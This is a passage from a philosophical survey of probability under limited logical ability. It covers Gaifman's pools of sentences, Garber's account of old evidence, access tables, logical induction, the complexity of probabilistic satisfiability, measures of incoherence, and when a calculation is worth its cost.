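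*Questioning GLS-coherence*, a later post by the same author, raises doubts about the model of limited reasoning behind the original result. Another post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes a distribution that must be coherent only with respect to truth tables, much like Gaifman's requirement for the Boolean closure. Its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit if the agent eventually hears every logical truth.

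### Garber: learning that A implies B

Gaifman's rule has the agent condition on a → c. Two decades earlier, *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) proposed conditioning on a different sentence, "a implies c", meaning that c follows logically from a. Garber wanted to explain how facts that scientists already know can support a new theory. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century. If a scientist is already certain of the evidence e, then Pr(h given e) = Pr(h) for any hypothesis h, so conditioning on e can't make h more probable. Garber's answer is that the scientist becomes more confident in h on discovering that h implies e.

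Gaifman's rule can't represent this discovery by conditioning on h → e. If Pr(e) = 1, then Pr(h → e) is already 1, so conditioning on h → e once it is proved leaves every probability the same.

Garber instead treats "h implies e" as a separate unit of the truth table, next to h and e. Like Gaifman, he works only with the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, and he compares the result to a hand-held calculator rather than a scientific robot. The truth table ignores the internal structure of "h implies e", so the agent can be unsure of it without being incoherent. To make the unit behave like an implication, he adds one requirement:

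Pr(A ∧ B ∧ "A implies B") = Pr(A ∧ "A implies B").

An agent therefore cannot give any weight to a row in which A is true, A implies B, and B is false. Garber proves that all such implications can still have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

In his numerical example, the agent is certain of e and has these weights:

| Row (e is true throughout) | Weight |
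|---|---|
| h true, "h implies e" true | 0.3 |
| h true, "h implies e" false | 0.1 |
| h false, "h implies e" true | 0.1 |
| h false, "h implies e" false | 0.5 |

At first Pr(h) = 0.4. When the agent discovers that h implies e, conditioning raises this to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The increase depends on the weights. Garber notes that h becomes more probable only if the agent thinks the implication is more likely when h is true than when h is false. In the example, these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. With other weights, the same discovery could leave the probability of h unchanged or lower it. Garber admits that he could not find an illuminating general description of when an increase is reasonable.

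Garber also considers an alternative that he attributes to Good, "evolving probability". On learning that h implies e, the agent sets Pr(e given h) to 1 and then restores coherence in some way. Garber objects that this doesn't determine the new probabilities, that it treats logical discoveries differently from empirical ones, and that it changes nothing when e is old evidence. He sees no reason for the different treatment, because in his view not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Gaifman's rule uses ordinary conditionalization, so it avoids the first two objections, at least for old sentences, but the third applies to it fully.

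Gaifman's framework could imitate Garber's solution. Logicians can express "there is a proof of e from h" as a sentence of arithmetic, so an agent's old pool could include this sentence with a probability below 1. If the sentence were then provable in the larger pool, the rule would require the agent to condition on it, and h could become more probable. But the agent would have to consider the implication before proving it, just as the agent with the column of numbers had to consider s first.

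Under Garber's requirement, an agent who is certain that a implies m and that m implies c must be certain of a → c, but may still doubt that a implies c. Further requirements could rule out this doubt, though Garber warns that each one would bring the agent closer to logical omniscience. He assumes that the agent can extend the old probabilities to new hypotheses, but like Gaifman, he gives no rule for choosing the new values.

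### Several sets of probabilities at once

The freedom Gaifman allows between pools can also apply to one person at a single time. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give the example of two people looking at a crossword entry with four blanks followed by M and T. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. If asked, the other would say at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but can't use this knowledge to fill in the blanks.

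Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an "access table". Each row pairs a kind of situation, such as "working on the puzzle without 'dreamt' in mind", with a probability function. The person should act on the probabilities for the situation they are in. In each situation some sentences are salient, meaning at the front of the person's mind. The probabilities for that situation must follow the usual rules for "not", "and" and "or" when applied to the salient sentences. Elga and Rayo call this local sentential coherence, and credit Gaifman's paper with inspiring it.

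A salient set is like a pool, except that sentences outside it still have probabilities. The functions are defined over possible worlds, including some where "and" or "or" works differently from how it does in English. A person who hasn't attended to a compound sentence may give some probability to worlds where it doesn't follow the normal truth table. Thinking about the sentence makes its logical behaviour obvious, and every row of the table is then conditioned on this information.

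In Elga and Rayo's main example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence amounts to saying that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both sunny and windy. In one of their models, if only three sentences are salient to Watson and they don't include all the parts of the complicated one, its probability is at least 1/8. At that probability the bet looks attractive. But Watson then attends to "it is sunny and not windy", then to the larger part that contains it, and so on. Each step adds a little more logical information, and by the end every row gives the complicated sentence probability 0.

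The order of Watson's thoughts doesn't affect his final probabilities, because all the conditioning takes place over one fixed set of worlds. If we extended this model to arithmetic, s would have a probability before the agent did the sum, and both routes in the column example would lead to 0.8. But the starting point would be much larger, since the functions must cover every sentence in advance. Elga and Rayo say that the theorist attributes an access table to Watson, and that Watson doesn't have to work with one himself. They also set aside two difficulties that affect Gaifman's rule by assuming that logical information never has probability 0 beforehand and that people never forget anything.

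Forgetting would shrink an agent's pool of sentences. If the smaller pool still contains the negation of each of its sentences, the agent can keep the remaining probabilities and still satisfy the four conditions. An agent who forgets the proof of a → c may therefore leave the probability of a at 0.5, but the conditions also allow them to return it to 0.7.

Access tables also handle overlapping pools better. Gaifman's rule applies when one pool contains the other. Suppose someone gives sentence *a* probability 0.7 using one pool and 0.3 using another, then combines the pools. If nothing new about *a* can be proved from the combined pool, the rule requires *a* to keep both probabilities, which is impossible. In an access table, the two rows can keep different probabilities because each has its own function. However, this leaves open what someone should think in a new situation that makes both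 pools salient.

### Logical induction: coherence in the long run

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives every sentence a price each day. If the price of X is 75 cents, traders can buy or sell, at that price, a ticket that pays a dollar if X is true. A separate process supplies a growing list of theorems. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Limiting characters rather than proof steps keeps each list finite whatever the axioms, because only finitely many strings have n characters or fewer.

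The main condition on the prices is the logical induction criterion. Roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money, if a computer can work out the trader's strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For example, one simple trader buys the cheaper of X and ¬¬X each day and sells the more expensive one. If the two prices stayed apart forever, this trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices must converge. Similar arguments show that the prices are fully coherent in the limit.

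On any given day the prices may be far from coherent. The algorithm lists prices for only finitely many sentences at a time and treats the rest as having a price of 0. If a sentence and its negation are both unlisted, both therefore have a price of 0, which Gaifman's condition (II) forbids for sentences in a pool. If neither were in the pool, he would give them no probability. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether they meet the criterion, so meeting it guarantees nothing about today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. Gaifman's conditions, by contrast, apply in full to someone who has one pool today and will never enlarge it.

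Still, logical induction can handle some of the cases where Gaifman's rule gives no answer. A price can rise after falling to 0, because the algorithm doesn't rely on conditionalization. The prices of new sentences don't stay arbitrary forever either. If the remote digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, which is what Savage's bettor would want.

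The algorithm could also learn how reliably rounded totals indicate exact ones. Suppose it met an endless series of columns whose exact totals it could not compute in time. If four in five of the columns with a rounded total above a million also had an exact total above a million, and no trader could find a pattern in the exceptions, the price of "the exact total is more than a million" would approach 80 cents for such columns. Gaifman's agent reached the same value, 0.8, in two steps, but it began with an opinion about a single column, whereas the algorithm would need a long record of similar ones.

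## How much logical ability does the framework still assume?

Gaifman admits that his agents are still idealized, because he assumes that they recognize every sentence that has a local proof. He remarks that searching for a proof can be hard even in a small collection of sentences. How unrealistic the assumption is depends on the version of the framework. An ordinary computer could easily meet conditions (I) to (IV), but the version over the Boolean closure, S+, can require more than any known method can do.

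### Finding every local proof

If someone writes out the whole pool as a list, a procedure called forward chaining finds every locally provable sentence:

1. Mark each sentence on the list that is an accepted axiom.
2. Whenever α and α → β both have a mark and β is on the list, mark β.
3. Stop when step 2 adds no more marks.

In the pool of p, p → q, q → r, q and r, the procedure first marks the three axioms (p, p → q and q → r), then q, then r. It needs to check a conditional only when it marks the conditional itself or its "if" part, so it checks each one at most twice. The running time is therefore roughly proportional to the total length of the sentences in the pool, as long as the procedure can quickly check whether a sentence is an accepted axiom. A laptop could probably handle a million short sentences in seconds.

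Computer scientists know this as a case of Horn satisfiability. Garg's *Horn and 2-SAT Satisfiability* defines a Horn formula as a set of clauses with at most one unnegated variable each, so each clause can be written as "if this and this, then that". Modus ponens has this form: if α and α → β are marked, then β is marked. In 1984, William Dowling and Jean Gallier published algorithms that solve such problems in time proportional to the length of the formula.

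The four conditions require slightly more than recognizing local proofs. Suppose the agent accepts "7 divides 91" and "if 91 is prime, then 7 does not divide 91", and the pool contains these sentences, their parts and the negations. There is no local proof of "91 is not prime", because modus ponens can't derive the negation of a conditional's antecedent from the falsity of its consequent. But "7 does not divide 91" has probability 0 by (II), so "91 is prime" must also have probability 0 by (III).

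A computer can find all such consequences with linear programming, a technique for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities of the sentences in the pool. The program sets the accepted axioms to 1, finds any other sentences that must have probability 1, adds the constraints that (III) and (IV) attach to those, and repeats. Each round adds at least one sentence, so the number of rounds can't exceed the size of the pool. Once no more sentences must have probability 1, each remaining sentence is below 1 in some solution. Averaging those solutions gives one in which all the remaining sentences are below 1, so no further constraints apply.

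This seems to conflict with Gaifman's remark that search can be hard in a small collection. One explanation is that people don't reason by forward chaining. Someone might have 500 cards with a sentence on each, 40 of which make up a proof of a theorem on one of the cards. If she reads all the cards and then tries combinations as they occur to her, she might need an afternoon to find the proof. She should presumably be unsure of the theorem until then, but if all 500 sentences are in her pool, the conditions require her to be certain of it from the start.

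Another explanation is that a pool can have a short description and still be too large to list. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^51 strings of 30 symbols, so forward chaining is no use for a pool described as "all sentences of up to 30 symbols".

Mathematicians also usually have to find the lines of a proof before they can put them together. The hard part for Cole was finding the factors of 2^67 − 1, which he could then use in a three-line proof. Under the framework, most of the difficulty of mathematics is therefore in assembling the pool, which the four conditions don't regulate.

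### A truth table with a million rows

The version over S+ is much more demanding, because the agent has to respect every relation that truth tables establish between sentences in the pool. If a pool has twenty units and the accepted axioms don't connect them, its truth table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows. With forty such units, it has about a trillion. These rows are the atoms of the algebra, its smallest nonzero elements.

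An agent can have coherent probabilities without writing down every row. They could treat the twenty units as independent, so that twenty probabilities fix the weight of every row. But people usually start with opinions about particular sentences and want to know whether those opinions are coherent.

This is the problem of probabilistic satisfiability, which Nils Nilsson proposed in its modern form in 1986. Given some sentences and a probability for each, the problem is to determine whether one can weight the rows of the truth table so that every sentence gets its probability. For example, suppose A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.3. The row where A is true and B is false must have a weight of at least 0.5, so A → B can't have a probability of 0.6.

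With more units the problem becomes hard. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that it is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

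If m probabilities are coherent, a list of at most m + 1 weighted rows is enough to certify it. Someone with thirty opinions about hundreds of units therefore needs at most 31 rows. The hard part is finding the right rows, since checking them takes only simple addition.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that the problem remains NP-complete even if each sentence is a single unit, a negated unit, or two of these joined by "or". Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network with three colours, which we can restate as a problem about timetables. Several committees must each meet once, in the morning, the afternoon or the evening, and some of them share members. An agent gives probability 1/3 to each sentence of the form "this committee meets in the morning", and likewise for the other two times. They are certain that no committee meets twice and that committees with a shared member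 meet at different times. These opinions look reasonable, but they are coherent only if a timetable without clashes exists:

- Suppose the opinions are coherent. Then some row has positive weight. Each committee's three sentences have probabilities that add up to 1, and no two of them are true together, so exactly one of the three is true in that row. The row is therefore a timetable without clashes.
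- Suppose such a timetable exists. Moving every meeting to the next time slot, with evening meetings moving to the morning, gives a second timetable, and doing it again gives a third. A weight of 1/3 on each of the three produces the agent's opinions.

If four committees all share members with one another, three slots clearly aren't enough. With hundreds of committees, it may be very hard to find out whether a timetable exists, and the agent must find this out to know whether giving everything 1/3 is coherent.

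Exploiting such an agent can be just as hard. If the agent's opinions don't fit together, some set of bets loses the agent money in every row. But to check that a proposed set of bets does this, a bookmaker has to find the row in which the agent does best, which amounts to maximum satisfiability, another NP-complete problem.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and some pools are easy. For instance, Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for sentences with at most two units each, if the links between units form no loops.

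Whether a number is prime can also affect the truth table directly. Let x and y be two unspecified numbers below 64, and let the pool contain twelve units such as "the last binary digit of x is 1". The rules of binary multiplication can be written using only "and", "or" and "not", so S+ contains a long sentence that amounts to "x and y are both greater than 1, and their product is 97". Since 97 is prime, this sentence is false in all 4,096 rows and must have probability 0, even if the agent accepts no axioms of arithmetic. The corresponding sentence for 91 is true in two rows, one for 7 × 13 and one for 13 × 7, so it can have any probability.

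The same construction works for a 400-bit prime, using about 800 units. The agent could still give "this number is prime" a probability of 0.7, if that sentence is a separate unit, but would have to be certain that no two numbers greater than 1 multiply to give the prime. That certainty is very close to the omniscience that Gaifman wanted to avoid.

In 1985, Ellery Eells raised a similar objection to Garber, and *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* endorses it. The objection is that however sparse a language is, some of its Boolean combinations are logical truths so complex that it would be unreasonable to require an agent to be certain of them.

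Gaifman could avoid this objection by keeping only the four conditions, but these let a → c be less probable than c, as in the example of multiples of 1001 and 13. As a compromise, he could draw a separate four-row table for each compound sentence in the pool whose two parts are also in the pool. This would rule out such cases, and linear programming could quickly check whether probabilities fit the tables. It would also let Pettigrew's student remain unsure of Peirce's Law, because no single table would cover the whole formula down to p and q.

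### Which sentences belong in the pool?

Gaifman's theory does not specify which sentences belong in the pool, although the choice can determine whether a credence is acceptable. If the pool contains only "91 is prime" and its negation, "91 is prime" can have any probability. Suppose the agent adds "if 91 is prime, then 7 does not divide 91" and its parts to the pool, and accepts the conditional. "91 is prime" can still have any probability, provided that "7 does not divide 91" is at least as probable. But if the agent also accepts "7 divides 91", the probability of "91 is prime" must be 0.

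Arithmetic settles every primality claim, so for each claim some finite pool of sentences forces its probability to 0 or 1, though no single finite pool does this for every number. A defender of logical omniscience could accept Gaifman's conditions and insist on a larger pool for each question.

Adding a single sentence to the pool can also take a theorem's probability from unconstrained to certain. Suppose a theorem has a proof of 1,000 lines, and a person's pool contains every line except one near the end. As with the missing q, the theorem might then have probability 0, and adding the line would raise it to 1. A real reader who has followed the other 999 lines would usually be almost certain of the theorem already. The framework permits this near-certainty but gives no reason for it.

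Choosing the pool by what a person has actually worked out would bring back the main weakness of Hacking's theory. The reader of the 500 cards would start with a small pool that grew as she combined the cards. But if the pool contained only sentences whose connections she had already noticed, she could never violate the conditions by missing a connection. One could instead follow Dogramaci and include every sentence the person ought to have considered, but that requires a standard from outside the theory.

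*Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* suggests a deeper reason for the difficulty, which is that people fall short of omniscience mainly because they have limited resources for reasoning in their language. Restricting the language doesn't describe that limit. Gaifman could answer that a finite pool of sentences represents limited resources. This seems right for memory and paper, since people can keep only so many sentences in view, but less so for time, because the reader of the cards has the same 500 sentences in front of her all afternoon.

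### Recalling the seventh digit of π but not the sixth

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that theories like Gaifman's are still too restrictive. They ask how his agents should make decisions, and they argue that people's actual uncertainty about mathematics need not follow any rule of deductive closure, even a weak one. They have given the example of someone who recalls the seventh decimal digit of π, which is 6, but not the sixth, which is 2.

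The usual ways of calculating π produce the sixth digit before the seventh. If people knew only what they could derive with limited effort, anyone who knew the seventh digit should also know the sixth. A limit on deduction therefore seems to misdescribe someone who knows the seventh digit but not the sixth.

But Gaifman's framework can describe this person, because the accepted axioms include theorems that the agent already knows, however they came to know them. The pool can contain "The seventh digit is 6" as an accepted axiom, along with ten sentences about the sixth digit, without containing a calculation of π. The person can then give each of the ten a probability of 1/10 without violating any condition. If they are only 90 per cent sure of the seventh digit, the sentence isn't an axiom and can have a probability of 0.9.

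So the example doesn't refute Gaifman's account, but the reply works only for gaps in what people recall, and only because somebody has fitted the axioms and the pool to the person's memory. Suppose the person remembers every line of a calculation of the sixth digit but hasn't put the lines together. They are then in the same position as the reader of the cards, and new axioms can't make their uncertainty coherent. New axioms also can't help someone who considers the ten possible digits one at a time and gives them probabilities that add up to 1.2. In both cases, Gaifman would have to remove from the pool sentences that the person has clearly considered.

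Seidenfeld and colleagues also describe a statistician who can't calculate her own probability. A point falls at random inside a circle, and she knows it has a 2/π chance of landing inside an inscribed square. But she knows only the first five decimals of π, so she can work out that the chance is between 0.636618 and 0.636621, but not whether it is above or below 0.63662. Gaifman's framework requires an exact probability for "the point lands in the square" if that sentence is in the pool. She could choose 0.63662 without breaking any of the four conditions, but she would have no reason to prefer it to 0.636619.

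### Measuring incoherence instead of ruling it out

Seidenfeld and colleagues would rather accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. They point out that rounding coherent probabilities to either two or ten decimal places may make them incoherent, but the two errors hardly seem equally bad.

Doubling all the bets doubles a guaranteed loss, so the size of the loss alone is not a good measure of incoherence. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane therefore divide the loss by the amount at risk, which they call the escrow. They calculate one rate from the amount the incoherent person puts at risk and another from the amount the opponent puts at risk. Their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) also uses a viewpoint that is neutral between the two.

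Take three claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that a large number leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Suppose someone gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and treats all three remainders as possible. The person's rate of loss works out as follows:

1. The person pays $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20 for three tickets, each worth a dollar if its claim is true. The total is $1.50.
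2. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person loses 50 cents whatever the remainder is.
3. The most they could lose on each ticket is its price, so the total escrow is $1.50.
4. The rate of loss is 0.50/1.50, or 1/3.

More generally, if the probabilities add up to some q above 1, the highest rate of loss is (q − 1)/q. But the opponent can raise their own rate of gain by selling only the first two tickets. This brings in $1.30 and costs at most a dollar, guaranteeing a profit of 30 cents. The opponent risks 40 cents on the first ticket and 30 on the second, so the rate of gain is 0.30/0.70, or 3/7.

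The same credences have different degrees of incoherence on different measures. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares several measures, including some based on Dutch book losses and some based on distance to the nearest coherent credences, and recommends one of each of these two kinds.

For a single mathematical claim, the person's own rate of loss doesn't show how far their credence is from the truth. Someone with credence 0.1 in "the sixth decimal digit of π is 2" would sell a dollar ticket on it for 10 cents and be certain to lose 90 cents. No other outcome is possible, so 90 cents is also the most they could lose, and the rate is 1. With a credence of 0.99, they would be certain to lose one cent, which is again the most they could lose, so the rate is still 1. The neutral measure divides the loss by the one-dollar stake instead, which gives rates of 0.9 and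 0.01.

The neutral rate for a single mathematical claim is therefore the distance between the credence and the truth. Oddly, the person who tested 91 with base 9 became more incoherent by responding sensibly to the result, which raised their credence in the false claim that 91 is prime from 0.88 to at least 0.967. They also couldn't have calculated the rate without knowing whether 91 is prime.

Seidenfeld and colleagues can reply that people don't need to know their rate of incoherence to reduce it. They prove that, under certain conditions, someone who starts with incoherent probabilities and keeps applying Bayes's rule to random data will almost surely see the neutral rate fall to 0. The statistician could start with a uniform distribution for 2/π, as if it might be any number from 0 to 1. Her estimate would be 0.5, which is off by about 0.137. If 60 of 100 random points landed in the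 square, Bayes's rule would change her estimate to 61/102, or about 0.598, which is off by about 0.039. Likewise, someone who kept testing 91 with new random bases would almost certainly find a witness before long.

Bayes's rule can also help people who remain incoherent. Suppose the person with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 must price a bet on the third claim, and the bet will be called off if the second claim is true. Bayes's rule gives a price of 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25, and at this price the new bet does not increase the person's rate of loss.

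One could also combine the two approaches by measuring incoherence relative to a pool, counting only the rows of its truth table that the accepted axioms leave open. Someone who is certain of α and α → β but gives β a probability of 0.3, as Hacking allows, would have a neutral rate of 0.7. The person who tested 91 with base 9 would have a rate of 0, because nothing in their pool proved that 91 is composite. The reader of the 500 cards could start with a credence of 0.5 in the theorem and a rate of 0.5, and her rate would fall as she became more confident. Calculating this rate doesn't require knowing any arithmetic beyond the accepted axioms, but a large pool could still require searching an enormous truth table.

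## Is it reasonable to bet and act on these probabilities?

Gaifman defends acting on such probabilities by comparing two collections of 1,000 stones. In the first, 20 of the stones are of a type someone wants. In the second, each stone has a number on it, and 20 of the numbers are prime. A stone drawn at random from either collection has a 1 in 50 chance of being one of the 20.

Suppose there is a test for each collection that each of the 20 always passes and any other stone passes at most a quarter of the time, independently of earlier tests. Rabin's test works this way for the numbers, and a chemical test might do so for the type of stone. The odds start at 49 to 1 against the drawn stone being one of the 20. Ten passes divide those odds by at least 4^10, which leaves at most 49 to 1,048,576. The chance that the stone is not one of the 20 is then at most about 1 in 21,400 for either collection.

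The cases differ once the person reads the number on the stone, because the standard axioms then require "this number is prime" to have a probability of 0 or 1. The axioms don't require this for the other collection, where thinking about a stone can't reveal its type.

For someone who has to act, this difference may not matter much. A laboratory could identify the type of the stone, and a long calculation could show whether the number is prime. A person who can do neither is in the same position with both stones. If they paid 2 cents for a ticket on every stone, and each winning ticket paid $1, they would spend $20 and get $20 back with either collection.

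Some numbers can be ruled out as prime with almost no thought. Someone who draws 91,406 and still gives it a 1 in 50 chance of being prime has ignored the final 6, which shows that the number is even. But they would make the same mistake with an ordinary stone if they ignored an obvious mark that they knew stones of the wanted type never have.

### When is a calculation worth its cost?

Gaifman adopts Hacking's principle that computation is like experiment in that both take time and money, and both can improve a decision.

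In Hacking's example, someone bets on the products of binary numbers. Without calculating, the bettor expects to make 80 cents. Calculating the product first raises this to $2.40, minus 25 cents for each step. Calculating is therefore better if it takes six steps, which leaves an expected 90 cents, but not if it takes seven, which leaves 65 cents.

A bettor who thinks an even-money bet of $4 is 60 per cent likely to win can expect to gain 0.6 × $4 − 0.4 × $4, or 80 cents, by taking it without calculating whether it will win. A bettor who calculates first can decline the bet when it would lose, so the expected winnings rise to 0.6 × $4, or $2.40. Standard probability theory assumes that bettors are logically omniscient and would gain nothing from calculating, so it can't explain why anyone should pay to do it.

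I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in such choices, free information never lowers expected utility, provided that the person will conditionalize on it and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Pettigrew notes that Savage seems to have known this by 1954. Let u(o, w) be the utility of option o in case w, and suppose the information will show which of the groups E₁, ..., Eₖ contains the actual case.

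- Acting now is worth V₀, the highest value that any single option gives to the sum of Pr(w) × u(o, w) over all cases.
- Acting after learning is worth V₁. To find it, choose the best option separately for each group, work out the same sum within that group, and add the results.

V₁ can't be lower than V₀, because the person could always choose the same option in every group. V₁ is higher if some possible result would lead them to choose a better option. They should get the information if it costs less than V₁ − V₀, which is $2.40 − $0.80 = $1.60 for the binary products.

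The result also shows when someone can stop testing a number. Suppose a person has drawn a numbered stone that passed ten tests, and will lose $1,000 if they act as though the number is prime and it isn't. Proving whether it is prime would save them at most $1,000/21,400 on average, or about 5 cents. If the possible loss were a million dollars, a proof could be worth up to $47, and most people with a computer should get the proof.

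The theorem applies to Gaifman's agent only if the possible results already have probabilities. In the earlier example of a column of numbers, a was "the numbers add up to more than a million" and s was the same claim about the rounded numbers. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in a and can bet a dollar on it at even money. With s in the pool, a has a probability of 0.8 given s and 0.2 given ¬s. Adding the rounded numbers first would then be worth 30 cents, because half the time s would turn out to be true, making the bet worth 60 cents on average. If s isn't in the pool, the agent lacks the probabilities needed to calculate this, and adding the rounded numbers may seem like a waste of time.

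Pettigrew uses Good's theorem to decide when people are to blame for not reasoning. A competent person could see with almost no effort that "if neither A nor B is true, then A is not true" is a logical truth, so they have no excuse for doubting it. A logic teacher who has derived De Morgan's laws (the rules for negating "and" and "or") a hundred times would be irrational to doubt them, but a first-year student might not be, because deriving them would take the student much more effort. The effort required seems a better test of whether ignorance is excusable than how complicated a formula looks.

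However, a person's credences may not determine what information is worth. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to "1001 divides n" and 0.4 to "13 divides n", has no opinion about the two together, and can make an even-money bet of a dollar on the first. Finding out whether 13 divides n would be worth 20 cents if they gave a probability of 0.1 to both being true, but nothing if they gave it 0.28. Pettigrew says that in such cases people must get the information only if it is worth its cost however the missing probabilities are filled in, so this person doesn't have to pay anything for it.

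### Must people use all their evidence?

Under the requirement of total evidence, people should base their credences on all the evidence they have. Good's theorem explains why this is usually sensible, since using evidence can't make a decision worse in expectation if getting and using it takes no money, time or effort. But someone who has read a 400-bit number arguably has all the evidence that determines whether it is prime. If they had to use all of it, they would have to do the whole calculation before betting a dollar.

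Under Gaifman's revised requirement, a person should use what they can deduce from their evidence as long as the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort of deducing it. This doesn't permit anyone to ignore an easy deduction, such as noticing that a number ends in 6.

Good's imaginary Stooge avoids the calculation by not telling the statistician which number he tested. Seidenfeld and colleagues connect this approach with a failure of total evidence, since the statistician ignores the number even when using it would take little effort. Gaifman's agent also leaves some evidence unused, but only while using it would take more effort than the stakes justify. If the stakes go up, the agent can start calculating.

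### Does working out the cost lead to a regress?

A person has to reason to find out whether a calculation is worth the effort. That reasoning takes effort too, so they should apparently first work out whether it is worthwhile, and so on without end, so that nobody could ever start.

Gaifman addresses this worry in his eighth note. One reply that fits his account is that experiments raise the same problem. A doctor spends time deciding whether to order a blood test, but nobody concludes that doctors can never reasonably order tests. People stop the regress with rough estimates and habits. Hacking's bettor, for example, can see at a glance about how many steps a short multiplication will take. The calculation can't be worth more than $1.60, so spending two dollars' worth of time planning it would be foolish.

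Rough estimates work less well when nobody knows how long a calculation will be. Suppose the bettor expects a multiplication to take six steps, and after six learns that six more are needed. The $1.50 already spent can't be recovered. Finishing costs another $1.50 and still adds $1.60, assuming the bettor can't infer anything about the answer from the unfinished calculation. The bettor should therefore go on, even though they will have paid $3.00 in total for a calculation worth $1.60. Each decision was reasonable given what they knew at the time, but the original estimate was wrong. Mathematicians looking for a proof usually have even less idea how many steps remain.

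MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, deals with the regress differently. He sets a limit on computing time and asks which method of assigning credences does best within it. He assumes that the theorist comparing the methods can always analyse them, and admits that this isn't true. Without that assumption, he would have to model the theorist's uncertainty too, which starts a regress. On his view, the best method within the limit is the rational one even if nobody can find it. This gives a clear standard for judging people's credences, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide when to stop calculating.

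### Levi: a shortfall that people should remedy

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejects the comparison between deduction and experiment. In his view, someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is already committed to all their consequences. Failing to recognise one is a defect, which they are committed to remedying as far as they can. Someone who doesn't know how a hidden die landed has no such defect, because nothing they believe commits them to an answer.

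Gaifman can reply by appealing to the principle about costs. If a binary product takes seven steps to calculate, fixing the defect would leave Hacking's bettor 15 cents worse off on average, so it would be strange to call the bettor irrational for not fixing it.

Levi could answer that a commitment can exist even when nobody should act on it yet, just as someone who can't repay a loan this year still owes the money. This is a fair point, but a bettor deciding what to pay for a ticket today needs a probability, and they can't tell from the commitment whether that probability is 0 or 1. The commitment does explain why someone shown that 91 = 7 × 13 has to give up the belief that 91 is prime, but Gaifman's conditions already require this once the equation and the short proof from it are in the pool.

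Pettigrew offers a way to keep part of Levi's contrast. He discusses a thesis of the philosopher Declan Smithies, that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical facts. For a being that could do any deduction instantly and without using resources, Good's theorem would require logical omniscience. The same being might still need resources for experiments, so it wouldn't have to know every empirical fact. This contrast depends entirely on the resources needed, because if experiments used none either, the being would have to do them too. Levi, however, thinks that deduction is special whatever resources it takes.

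### What decides whether a ticket pays?

The tickets discussed so far pay if an arithmetical claim is true. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane ask what determines whether such a ticket pays.

If a loss counts as sure whenever the mathematical truth guarantees it, then any credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a mathematical claim exposes the person to a sure loss, as with the earlier 39-cent ticket on a false primality claim.

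Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss the problem using de Finetti's "prevision game", in which a person names a price for a quantity and must buy or sell at that price, whichever the opponent chooses. For a mathematical constant such as a digit of π, the only price that avoids a sure loss is its actual value. If something other than the truth determines the payoffs, we need to know what it is and why a price for that bet should measure the person's credence in the mathematical claim.

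Hacking proposes a contract that pays when the truth is found out. This works well for "2^400 − 593 is prime", because a computer can settle the claim quickly. It works less well for claims that may stay open for centuries or never be settled. MacFie discusses Kurt Gödel's example of the claim that, for each n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²-th is not 0. MacFie points out that there may be no proof or refutation of this claim, in which case a bet on it has no defined outcome.

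Hacking's contract pays neither side if nobody ever finds out, and this affects its price. Suppose someone gives the claim about π a probability of 0.9. If the claim is false, a long enough calculation will find the run of zeros, so they put the chance of people finding out at 80 per cent. If it is true, finding out would require a proof, and they put the chance of that at only 20 per cent.

- A ticket that pays a dollar when people discover that the claim is true is worth 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 cents.
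- A ticket that pays a dollar when people discover that it is false is worth 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 cents.

These prices add up to 26 cents. If they were the person's credences, they would violate condition (II), which requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. The prices measure how likely the person thinks each discovery is, not how likely they think the claim is to be true.

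The contract could instead refund the bettor if nobody finds out. The fair price for a ticket on the claim would then be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 cents, and a ticket on its negation would cost about 31 cents. The prices now add up to a dollar, but 69 cents is still well below the person's credence of 0.9. The refund makes the price equal the credence only if people are as likely to find out if the claim is true as if it is false. So Hacking's contract is a good test for claims that people will almost certainly settle, including most of Gaifman's examples, but not for all of mathematics.

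### A loss that the bettor could not foresee

Even if the truth does determine the payoffs, Hacking thinks a sure loss shows that someone is incoherent only if a person who knows no more than they do could see it coming. A bookmaker who has looked under the cup can always win money from someone betting on a hidden die, but this doesn't show that the bettor was unreasonable to give each face 1/6. Similarly, a bookmaker who has factorized t can use that knowledge to win money from someone who thinks t is probably prime, but the bettor's credences may still be coherent.

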